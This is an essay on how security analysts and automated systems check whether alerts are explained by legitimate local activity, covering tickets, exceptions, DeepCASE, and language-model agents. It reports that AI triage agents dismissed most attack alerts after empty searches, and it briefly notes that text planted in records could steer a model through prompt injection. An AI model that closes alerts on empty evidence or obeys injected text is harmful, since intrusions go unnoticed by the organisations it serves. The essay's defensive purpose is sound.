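An explanation can be true of similar events in general without showing who caused this one. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university SOC, where two of them worked as analysts and built an AI assistant that gathers evidence and drafts reports. Of 108 tickets that other analysts ran through it, the assistant labeled 40 uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 were the same alert, about a type of web address that Cloudflare gives to tunnels, which make a computer on a private network reachable from the internet.

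Students at that university run their own devices, so tunnels are ordinary there. Banstola and colleagues describe the deciding fact as a base rate that "lives in the analyst's head", and they attribute the assistant's doubt to missing knowledge, not bad reasoning. The base rate makes an intrusion less likely, but it can't show who set up a particular tunnel. An intruder could also use one to get back into the network. That risk may be acceptable on a student's laptop, but not on a server that holds student records.

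A prediction is a better check if the analyst makes it before the alerts arrive, because an analyst who already has an alert open can adjust almost any explanation to fit it. The SOC can use the ticket to predict one alert from each of 400 machines between 2 and 3 a.m. If 403 machines raise alerts, the ticket doesn't explain the extra three, even though all the alerts look alike. The analyst can also write down what accounts for each detail of a single alert. 3CX's clean virus scan would have failed this check because it didn't explain why the program was injecting code.

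An intruder who controls a machine can rename its files and tamper with its logs. If the intruder also controls the deployment system, that system's log is no better evidence than the machine's. A ticket in a separate system is harder to fake, particularly if one person wrote it and another approved it before the event. A ticket opened after the alert is much weaker evidence.

### Tickets, asset lists and empty searches

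Matching an alert to a record can take several steps. At the university, analysts used the SIEM to find the internal address involved, checked the log of address assignments to find which device had it, and then looked up the device's registered owner. Networks often reassign addresses, so an analyst who looks up who has the address now, instead of who had it when the alert fired, may get the wrong person.

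The records can also be missing or out of date. On 12 of the 108 tickets, the assistant's lookups found nothing, and an analyst had to identify the device, the user or the content of the traffic by hand. If IT retired a server in March and gave its name to a new machine, an analyst using February's asset list would explain the alert with details of the wrong computer. A ticket that covers "monthly updates" with no end date matches every Sunday, including one on which IT cancelled the job.

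Analysts should be especially careful when a search finds nothing. Tsegai and colleagues examined how five kinds of AI agent investigated the alerts in their simulation. When an agent's searches for related activity returned no records, four of the five kinds dismissed at least 88% of the alerts that belonged to the attack. The agents treated the empty results as a reason to close the alert, although they showed only that those searches had found nothing. Human analysts may do the same with "no other suspicious activity on this host", which is reassuring only if the logs would have recorded such activity.

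The best of the five systems missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, and in which a separate agent challenges each proposed verdict. It missed seven attack alerts (3.1%) but passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. The improvement can't be attributed to the stricter standard alone, because the system differed from the others in several ways. The increase in escalations was also modest partly because 18% of the alerts were real attacks, far more than in most SOCs.

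### Comparing the run with the approved job

For a more exact check, the analyst can use the endpoint tool's record to compare the script's fingerprint, signer, parent process (the program that started it) and start time with those of the approved job. Software can do most of this check.

Fingerprints are the most useful of these, as long as the analyst checks both the script and the file it downloaded. An intruder can replace the file on the internal server without changing the script. The reference fingerprints should come from the ticket or from wherever IT built the file, since a fingerprint taken from the internal server would match the intruder's file.

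A code signature is easy to misread, because Microsoft's signature on PowerShell doesn't verify the script that PowerShell is running. If an organization signs its own scripts, that signature is stronger evidence that a script is legitimate, unless the intruder can use the signing key.

Checking the parent process can rule out the local explanation in some cases. The deployment software should have started the script, so if a Word document or a remote login session started it, the monthly schedule doesn't explain the alert. But a script launched by an intruder who controls the deployment system will also have the right parent process, and then only the fingerprints and the list of machines might reveal the intrusion.

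Any edit to a script changes its fingerprint. If IT writes the date into the script each month, the fingerprint will never match the previous one, and analysts will learn to ignore the mismatch. IT could avoid this by keeping the date in a separate file or recording a new fingerprint with each ticket.

### The second phone at FireEye

Sometimes the quickest check is to ask the person whose account was involved. In late November 2020, the security company FireEye got an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out, according to the *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, his February 2021 testimony to two US House committees about the incident. Staff followed up anyway and found that the employee had not registered the phone.

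Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* quotes Mandia calling the phone registration a "severity-zero alert" at first. The obvious explanation was that the employee had bought a new phone. That is usually why people register one, but a single question to the employee was enough to refute it in this case.

FireEye then had more than 100 people working on the intrusion. It announced the breach on 8 December, but still didn't know how the intruders had got in. After following up almost every other lead, investigators took apart the code of SolarWinds Orion, the network management software FireEye used, and found a malicious implant in its updates. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published ways to detect the implant the next day. Mandia said that the implant had led to breaches at dozens of organisations and left thousands more vulnerable, and that the victims didn't know until somebody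 told them.

His statement is a company's account of its own breach, so it focuses on what the company did well. The phone alert also came after the intruders were inside. Still, if someone had closed it, FireEye would have needed another reason to start the investigation that led to SolarWinds.

### Bots that ask the account holder

By 2016, some companies had automated this check. *Distributed Security Alerting*, published that year by the workplace messaging company Slack, describes a bot that messages an employee as soon as the monitoring system detects something suspicious and asks whether they did it. An employee who says yes must confirm with a second login factor on their phone. If they say no, or don't answer within a few minutes, the alert goes to the security team. Alerts about some actions go to the team whatever the employee says.

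The confirmation requires a second factor because an intruder may be using the employee's account. In Slack's example, an intruder who has stolen an employee's login key runs a sensitive command and could answer the bot's message in her name. Without her phone, the intruder can't complete the confirmation, and deleting the message only escalates the alert.

Dropbox, the file storage company, built its own version about a year later and released the code. Dropbox's *Meet Securitybot* gives the example of a colleague, Chris, who runs the network scanner nmap about six times a day. Dropbox thought ignoring such alerts was tempting but dangerous. Before the bot, its security team contacted employees by hand, which took a lot of time, and the team still couldn't follow up on some alerts.

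Some companies now routinely ask staff to explain alerts about their own activity. GitLab (2025), which makes software for developers, reported that 40% of its security alerts went to the staff member concerned, mainly low-priority ones such as administrative activity. Unanswered alerts go automatically to the incident response team, and the company keeps the answers for audits. GitLab's *Security Operations On-Call Guide* tells engineers to hand over any alert about their own activity, so that nobody closes an alert based only on their own explanation.

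### How confirmation fails

Confirmation through a second factor proves less when the alert is about the second factor itself. At FireEye, the intruder had a phone registered to the employee's account, so a confirmation request might have gone to the intruder. Elastic uses the same kind of event, a newly registered login device, to illustrate its own system. Its software finds the employee in the asset database and sends a Slack message, and a click on "Yes: This Was Me" closes the case. Elastic doesn't mention a second factor in its description. For this type of alert, it would be safer to call the employee on a number the company had before the new device appeared.

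The real account holder can also wrongly confirm a login. For *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2024) recruited people for what seemed to be a psychology study and had them create an account. A week later, 119 of them received an email about a login they had not made. Only 26 (22%) changed their password, and 11 (9%) later said they had not acted because the login was theirs.

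The researchers think those 11 probably wanted to give an acceptable answer. The false login was also hard to spot because the researchers had chosen a common browser and a populous state, which happened to match the real details of 10 participants. The accounts were worth little to participants, so employees may be more careful with work accounts. Slack's rule about silence would help with the larger problem in this study, which was that people did nothing, but not with someone who says yes out of habit.

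Employees are more likely to answer out of habit if the bot asks often. Dropbox sends fewer messages by letting most alerts "snooze" after an answer, assuming that several uses of the same command in a row, in the same context, come from the same person. That is usually correct, but an intruder who takes over the session during the snooze is covered by the employee's earlier confirmation. A short snooze, limited to one machine and one command, reduces this risk.

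The 2 a.m. script is also hard to confirm, because a deployment account has no phone and the engineer who scheduled the job is asleep. If every unanswered message escalated after a few minutes, maintenance nights would overwhelm the people on call. The company could ask the engineer to confirm the details in a ticket beforehand. If an analyst still has to ask, "Which file did you install last night, and on which machines?" gets an answer that the analyst can compare with the alert. An engineer asked "Is this your script?" may say yes because the script is theirs, even if someone else ran it.

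A managed security provider may be unable to check a local explanation because it has no access to the client's tickets and its only contact is a service desk that is closed on Sundays. If the provider closes the alert because nobody objected, its records will look the same as if the client had confirmed the activity. The provider and client could agree beforehand whom to call at night and what the provider may do if no one answers, such as disconnecting a laptop until morning, though disconnecting a hospital's server would be a much harder decision.

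### What the checks cost

Analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study estimated how long it took to close a ticket by hand. One said 10 to 20 minutes, another said about 15 minutes and up to an hour for something new, and a third said 8 minutes for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones. These estimates fit the 15 minutes assumed in the earlier calculations, although they are recollections, not measurements.

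With the AI assistant, the same three analysts had median times of 9.9, 7.6 and 20.6 minutes. Banstola and colleagues estimated a time saving of 30% to 50%, based mostly on the analysts' own reports. The measured times include interruptions, which makes the assistant look slower than it was, but the analysts also chose which tickets to give it. They hardly used the assistant until it attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The screenshots let them confirm that the lookup had happened, but not that the record was correct.

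If the SOC spent 15 minutes on each of the monthly script's 400 alerts, the checks would take 100 hours. If an analyst instead spends 15 minutes checking the ticket once, and software then compares the machine names and fingerprints, only the alerts that don't match need a person's attention. The five questions therefore take the least time per alert when the alerts are repetitive, and those are also the alerts that analysts are most tempted to close unread.

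### Rereading a sample of closed alerts

Some bad explanations will still get through, so a SOC should regularly pick closed alerts at random and have someone investigate them again. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how Expel, a managed security provider, did this. Its analysts handled about 500 alerts a day, and every day an inspector reviewed a random 20 against a check sheet. The sample size came from ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting batches of goods. A day failed if more than four of the 20 had defects. *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) reports that analysts at Intezer, another security company, recheck a random 5% of the alerts that its automated system has processed.

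Expel's limit is lenient for a single day. If one closure in five had a defect, the day's sample would still pass about 63% of the time. But a month of daily samples would show such a problem clearly.

How many alerts to reread depends on what the SOC wants to learn. Rereading 100 a month may be enough to find out how often analysts close alerts for poor reasons. At 15 minutes each, five alerts every working day would take 25 hours a month. If 20 of the 100 explanations failed the five questions, the true failure rate would probably be between 13% and 29%.

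Finding missed intrusions takes far more work. In the imaginary SOC where 90% of intrusions have the marks of legitimate activity, analysts closed 9,018 alerts with those marks, and 18 of them were intrusions. A sample of 100 would have only about an 18% chance of including at least one. A 5% sample, or 451 alerts, would have a 60% chance and take about 113 hours to reread. For a 95% chance, analysts would have to reread about 1,380 alerts, which would take 345 hours. If they had missed only one intrusion, they would have to reread nearly all the closed alerts for the same chance.

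So a clean sample of 100 suggests that the analysts' reasoning is sound, but it is weak evidence that no intruder got past them. A SOC with limited time could reread a larger share of the alerts from its most valuable machines. If 200 of the 9,018 came from servers with customer records, rereading all 200 would take 50 hours. Reviewers should still choose alerts at random within each group, because otherwise they will tend to pick the ones that already looked odd. The sample should also include alerts closed by a standing exception, if the tool records them.

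The reviewer should be someone other than the analyst who closed the alert, and should reach a verdict before reading the original explanation. The reviewer also needs new evidence. When Tsegai and colleagues had an AI agent review its own verdicts, it corrected 16 wrong ones but changed 79 right ones to wrong, often by reinterpreting what it had already found. People may do better, but a reviewer who consults the same outdated asset list will probably repeat the original mistake. Asking the engineer who owns the script could settle the matter if the engineer still remembers that Sunday and the SOC still has the logs.

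## Can local knowledge be built into the detection system?

Once an analyst has checked the ticket for the monthly script, most of next month's check repeats that work. A SOC can avoid some of this repetition by building the local knowledge into the software that raises or sorts alerts. It can write an exception, train a system on analysts' past decisions, or let a language model read the organisation's records. Exceptions are the most rigid of these options and the easiest to inspect. A language model can use facts that nobody thought to turn into a rule, but how it uses them is harder to predict.

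### Exceptions

The tool checks each event against the conditions in the exception and raises no alert if they all hold. Every condition left out makes the exception wider. Suppose the company wants to silence the alerts on the 2 a.m. script, which runs on 400 machines for one hour a month.

| What the exception covers | Machine-hours a year without alerts | What an intruder would still need |
|---|---|---|
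| Anything the deployment account does | 3,504,000 | The account |
| Anything the account does in the maintenance hour | 4,800 | The account and the right hour |
| The approved script and file, in the maintenance hour | 4,800 | A malicious file that IT has approved |

The narrowest version takes the most upkeep because IT has to supply new fingerprints whenever it changes the script or the file, which is probably why busy teams write the wide one.

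An exception can also remain in place after the reason for it is gone. If IT replaces its deployment software in June, the old account should become inactive, and any activity from it in July would be very suspicious. An exception without an end date would hide that activity. With an end date, somebody has to confirm from time to time that the reason still holds.

The tool should record what each exception suppressed so that a reviewer can check it. In the example, the reviewer expects 400 matches a month. If there are none, the company can delete the exception, and if there are 460, the exception is suppressing something besides the script.

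Many SIEMs can also suppress repeats for a fixed time, which amounts to an exception with a built-in expiry. *DEEPCASE*, a 2022 paper by van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, tested this on about seven million events from 20 organisations. Combining repeats within 15 minutes into one alert halved the number of alerts, and combining them over a day cut it by 88%. Each combined alert took the most common risk level among its events, which rated 0.79% of all events too low with the 15-minute period and 1.34% with the one-day period, or about 56,000 and 94,000 events. The longer period removed many more alerts with a fairly modest increase in risk, but the risk was not small even at 15 minutes.

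### How SOCs decide which rules to keep

*Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 professionals at nine organisations who write or change rules for network intrusion detection systems. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it raised, and 16 mentioned false positives. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern. One of the three worked in incident response, dealing with the consequences of missed attacks, and another had been an analyst for only six months.

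This is understandable, since a SOC can count its alerts every day but may never learn of an attack it missed. However, a low alert count doesn't show that a rule can catch attacks. One company tested new rules on the networks of several of its largest customers and took a lack of alerts as a sign that a rule was well written, even though a rule that could never detect anything would also produce no alerts.

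Local facts affected these decisions mostly when they made a rule noisy. A vendor sent one provider a rule that raised an alert on any use of SMB1, an outdated protocol for sharing files. Intruders can exploit SMB1, but many companies still used it for legitimate work. "It broke everything," one interviewee said. A colleague explained that a flood of alerts can also take down the database behind the SOC's tools.

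The provider couldn't simply add "except at these customers" to the vendor's rule. The people Vermeer and colleagues interviewed could switch off a purchased rule but not usefully edit it, because the vendor's next update would undo the change. One organisation's SOC routinely disabled vendor rules that raised too many false positives, and lost whatever those rules would have detected.

All but one of the providers had an introductory period, usually of several weeks, in which they asked about the customer's network, its most valuable machines and any unusual software. Two of them then wrote a separate set of fewer than 100 rules for each customer, whereas commercial sets can contain tens of thousands. A small set is easier to keep up to date as the network changes, but it can only detect threats its authors anticipated.

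The study records what people said about their decisions and didn't measure how many attacks the disabled rules would have caught. Seven of the 17 interviewees worked for one company. The rules were also written by hand, so customers may have more or fewer options for narrowing a vendor's learned detection, depending on the product.

### The exceptions for Exchange

For years, Microsoft advised customers who ran antivirus software on Exchange, its email server software, to exclude certain folders and programs from scanning. Microsoft's *Update on the Exchange Server Antivirus Exclusions* (February 2023) recommended removing the exclusions for two folders and two programs, one of which was PowerShell, the program that runs our 2 a.m. script.

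Microsoft warned that these exclusions could prevent the scanner from detecting webshells and backdoor modules. A webshell is a small program that an intruder hides on a web server to send it commands later. One excluded folder holds temporary files for web pages and the other holds parts of the web server itself, so an intruder's additions could easily end up in a folder the scanner skipped.

The old advice presumably had a sound reason, since antivirus scanning can slow down or disrupt a server. By 2023 the four exclusions were no longer necessary. Microsoft had confirmed that removing them did not affect the performance or stability of Exchange 2019 running with Defender, and believed the same was true of two older versions. Customers who had trouble could restore the exclusions and report the problem.

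An administrator could not have worked this out from the company's own network, because the reason for the exclusions lay in Microsoft's software. But Microsoft could only publish new advice, and each customer had to find the old setting and delete it. An exception that records who asked for it and why is much easier to find when the reason no longer applies. The post describes no breach that the exclusions concealed, so it is not evidence of how often intruders used this blind spot.

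### Learning from analysts' labels

Analysts leave a record of local knowledge whenever they close an alert as harmless, and a system can learn from those decisions without anyone writing a condition. Van Ede and colleagues called their version DeepCASE. It is semi-supervised, meaning that it learns from a large number of unlabeled events and a small number of labeled ones. It works as follows:

1. For each security event, DeepCASE collects up to ten earlier events on the same machine from the previous 24 hours.
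2. A neural network learns to predict the event from those earlier ones. In doing so, it gives each earlier event a weight, which is larger the more that event helps the prediction. If the network isn't confident enough, the event goes to an analyst.
3. DeepCASE groups events that have nearly the same weighted history. A group needs at least five members.
4. An analyst reads about ten examples from each group and gives the whole group the highest risk level found among them.
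5. A new event that matches a labeled group gets that group's label. DeepCASE discards it if the label is harmless and otherwise warns an analyst.

The weights let an analyst see which earlier events made the system treat two cases alike. This is more than many vendors' classifiers offer.

The researchers tested DeepCASE on five months of events from 20 organisations. In the first month, it sorted 94% of two million events into 1,642 groups. Analysts would have had to read about 16,000 examples and 111,000 events that fitted no group, which is 6% of the total. In the following months, 87% of events matched a known group and received a label automatically.

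Of about 6.1 million events labeled in this way, 47 (less than 0.001%) got too low a risk level. The huge number of harmless events lowers that rate. Among the 34,964 events that the SOC had rated medium risk or higher, the rate was 0.13% (44 events), which is still a good result. DeepCASE discarded the first sign of a known backdoor, but it raised a warning about another step of the same attack.

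Hand-written rules from other sources covered at most 37% of the events, but they rated over 99.5% of those correctly. DeepCASE was right about 91% of the events it labeled, and nearly all of its mistakes were overestimates of the risk. So a SOC should probably write precise rules for local facts where it can, and use a learned system for the many events that no rule covers.

DeepCASE also has no information about which organisations or machines matter more. Some of its underestimates arose because analysts had labeled a group using events on unimportant machines, and the label then applied to important ones. Labels could also be misapplied between organisations. If an event is harmless at one company because its IT department runs a certain script, that is a bad reason to discard a similar event at a company that has no such script. Vendors who learn from the grades that customers give their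 alerts face the same problem on a much larger scale.

The test also took the SOC's existing labels as correct. Ndichu and colleagues count DeepCASE among the few systems in their survey with the strongest kind of evidence, which comes from real operations with analysts involved. But the researchers simulated the analysts' part by replaying labels the SOC had already assigned. The results show that DeepCASE extends a SOC's past judgments faithfully. If the SOC had mistaken an intrusion for routine work, the test would have counted the same mistake by DeepCASE as a correct answer.

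According to Ndichu and colleagues, some newer methods use analysts' feedback to reorder alerts through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good decisions. Others learn to defer, which means deciding which alerts to leave to a person. Deferring on the right alerts could limit the damage from a wrong label, but the system learns which alerts to defer from the same analysts who supply the labels.

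### How one wrong label spreads

Suppose the company trains a system like DeepCASE on the 400 alerts from its maintenance night in March. IT's script triggered 392 of them, and an intruder who had taken over the deployment account triggered the other eight by running a changed copy of the script. The system puts all 400 in one group because the alerts and the events before them look alike.

An analyst reads ten alerts from the group. There is an 82% chance that all ten came from IT. Even if one came from the intruder, its account, hour and script name match IT's. The analyst labels the group harmless because IT runs that script every month. In April and May the intruder returns and reaches more machines.

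| Month | Alerts from IT | Alerts from the intruder | Alerts that an analyst reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 392 | 8 | 10 |
| April | 400 | 20 | 0 |
| May | 400 | 60 | 0 |

One decision has now dismissed 88 alerts about an intrusion. If analysts had read those alerts separately, with a 1 in 20 chance of noticing something wrong each time, they would have had about a 99% chance of catching at least one. The real chance would be lower, because an analyst who has closed 50 such alerts is unlikely to read the next one as carefully. Reading all 1,280 alerts at three minutes each would also have taken 64 hours. Still, the single decision gave the SOC one chance to notice the intruder instead of many small ones.

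The SOC can regain some of those chances by continuing to read ten alerts a month from groups it has already labeled. In May, such a sample would have about a 76% chance of including one of the intruder's alerts. The analyst would also have to check the list of machines or the file's fingerprint, because the alert alone would lead to the same conclusion as in March.

Correcting a group's label affects every alert in the group, just as mislabeling it does. If someone finds the changed script in June and relabels the group, the system can reopen all 1,280 alerts at once, provided that it kept them. If several analysts had closed the alerts separately, someone would have to search for each one.

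Large groups are the most dangerous. The largest harmless group that van Ede and colleagues found had about 584,000 members. If one in 1,000 events in a group of that size were malicious, a sample of ten would miss them all about 99% of the time, and the system would then discard about 584 malicious events. For groups that contain more than one risk level, the researchers calculated that reading ten examples gives an analyst about 85% confidence in the label, while 95 examples give 95% and 262 give 99%.

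### Language models with access to local records

A language model can use a local fact as written in, for example, a ticket or a wiki note. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe two ways of giving a model such facts. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. The second way is to use an agent, a language model with access to tools, which can run its own searches in systems such as the SIEM or the asset database.

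For the 2 a.m. script, an agent could find the change ticket and compare it with the alert, as an analyst otherwise would. Unlike an exception, this would also work if IT had moved the job to Saturday and noted the move only in the ticket's text.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides this work among several agents. One examines the sequence of behavior, others query outside systems for evidence, and another combines the findings into a decision that an analyst can check. The researchers, some of whom work for a security company, used records of real investigations that include each step the analysts took and what their tools returned. They report far fewer false positives than with a single language model, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the evidence from outside systems and how much from using several agents.

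*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a small prototype that receives information about how important each machine is. In one case, it closed an alert about a program that identified itself suspiciously to a website, because the program ran on a system that automatically builds and tests software. The prototype found every real threat, while a set of fixed rules found 75% of them, but the test had only six invented alerts and the difference was one alert. The rules also had the information about the machines, so the test compared two ways of using it and did not measure the benefit of adding it.

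The survey concludes that language models can reduce missed detections without more false alarms. Six alerts can't support that.

*Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test with and without context, though the context is technical. The study used recordings of staged attacks from an American defence research programme. Its system, a specialised machine-learning model rather than a language model, ranked alerts using three amounts of information: the alert itself, the chain of programs, files and connections that led up to it, and a projection of what would follow.

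When Karunasingha and colleagues' model used the chain of earlier events, it ranked more of the attack alerts in the top five than simpler methods did, by up to 28.6 percentage points on one set of recordings and up to 75 on another. Adding a projection of the next 40 minutes improved the attack alerts' average position on the second set from 22nd to between 8th and 9th. The benefit depended on how far ahead the model looked, and the researchers concluded that more context doesn't always give better results.

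In the paper's example of why this varies, the events before a late alert were enough to reveal the attack. An alert from early in the same attack had a plausible harmless history, and only later events revealed the attack. Our changed deployment script would also have a harmless history, so watching the machines for an hour might help more than collecting further facts about the account.

None of this measures how much a change ticket or a note about local habits helps a language model. A direct test would run the same agent on the same real alerts twice, once with the organisation's records and once without. The university study by Banstola and colleagues offers a rough hint, since one written sentence about students' tunnels might have settled the 15 identical alerts that left the assistant uncertain. That sentence would need the same limits as an exception.

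### What is hard to write down

*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* describes interviews with 15 practitioners from eight organisations about what makes a good report on an alert. One participant, who worked in security for a supplier of building control systems, said that "operational context is indispensable", because a machine's role can completely change what an alert means. Another said that without facts such as a machine's role or the results of on-site interviews, analysts often can't tell whether an alert is false. The study shows what practitioners want in a report, but it doesn't show how much context improves their decisions.

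The remark about interviews on site suggests a limit to all three methods, which is that some facts aren't in any database until an alert makes somebody ask about them. Staff rarely write down that a colleague likes to test new tools on Fridays, or that the finance department copies everything twice at the end of each quarter. They also rarely record what doesn't happen, such as a server never contacting other countries, though that fact can expose an intruder.

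An analyst may recognise a pattern without being able to describe it. A system that learns from the analyst's labels can learn some of these patterns, because the analyst can label an alert without explaining why. But the system doesn't learn the reasons for the labels, so it can't detect when those reasons stop applying.

The researchers think a SOC often can't realistically have complete and current knowledge of every environment. A more modest item on their checklist for reports is whether a report that attributes an alert to ordinary operations explains how those operations caused it. If analysts answered that question each time they closed an alert, they would gradually record the facts that matter most, those that explain alerts. A language model could turn the answers into notes, but a wrong explanation would then become a note too and spread as a wrong label does.

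### Who keeps the record true

Even facts that were right when someone wrote them down go out of date. Suppose a SOC has 500 notes about its organisation, and each has a 2% chance of becoming false in any month. If nobody checks them, about 108 will be false after a year. If the SOC checks every note once a quarter, no more than about 29 should be false at any time. At five minutes a note, that would take about 167 hours a year.

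The SOC usually can't check its notes about local systems alone, because the people who change those systems work elsewhere. The engineer who maintains the deployment script is the best person to confirm a note about it, but gains little from keeping the SOC's notes in order. Taking a fact from the system that produces it is more reliable. The deployment software already has a list of the machines in tonight's deployment, and the company can copy that list automatically instead of asking someone to type it into a ticket.

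Staff who manage detection rules have a similar problem with their own decisions. Vermeer and colleagues' interviewees most often asked for better documentation of the rules, including past changes, a request that came up in six of 17 interviews. An analyst who finds a disabled rule with no explanation can't know whether it is safe to switch it on again.

A detection system that uses the record also makes errors in the record harder to notice. An analyst who reads that a server belongs to the web team may remember that the team moved off it last year. An exception applies the outdated entry without that check, and a language model may repeat it confidently. The recommendation should therefore show which entry it is based on and when someone last confirmed that entry.

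### When an intruder can write to the record

When a tool closes alerts based on what a record contains, anyone who can edit the record can get alerts closed. This applies to exception lists, asset databases, tickets, notes and analysts' labels. Organisations often let many people edit their tickets and wikis because, before a tool relied on them, a false entry could only waste somebody's time.

An intruder may be able to create a convincing ticket, which limits how much any record can prove. If 5% of intruders could and would do so, at least 5% of intrusions would come with a matching ticket, and the likelihood ratio of a match couldn't be much below 0.05. The ticket could then lower the odds of an intrusion by a factor of about 20 at most, however exactly the machines, hour and fingerprints match.

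Language models add a further difficulty because they take both facts and instructions as text. Someone who can put text where the model will read it may be able to influence its decision directly, which is called prompt injection. Ndichu and colleagues say that evaluations of these systems should measure, among other things, resistance to it.

An organisation can protect the record as it would other sensitive systems, by restricting who may change it, requiring a second person to approve changes that silence alerts, and keeping a history of changes where the accounts that make them can't reach it. It can also raise an alert when the record changes, so that a new exception for the deployment account at 1 a.m. gets as much attention as the script that runs at 2 a.m. For its most valuable machines, it can let the record lower an alert's priority but not remove the alert.
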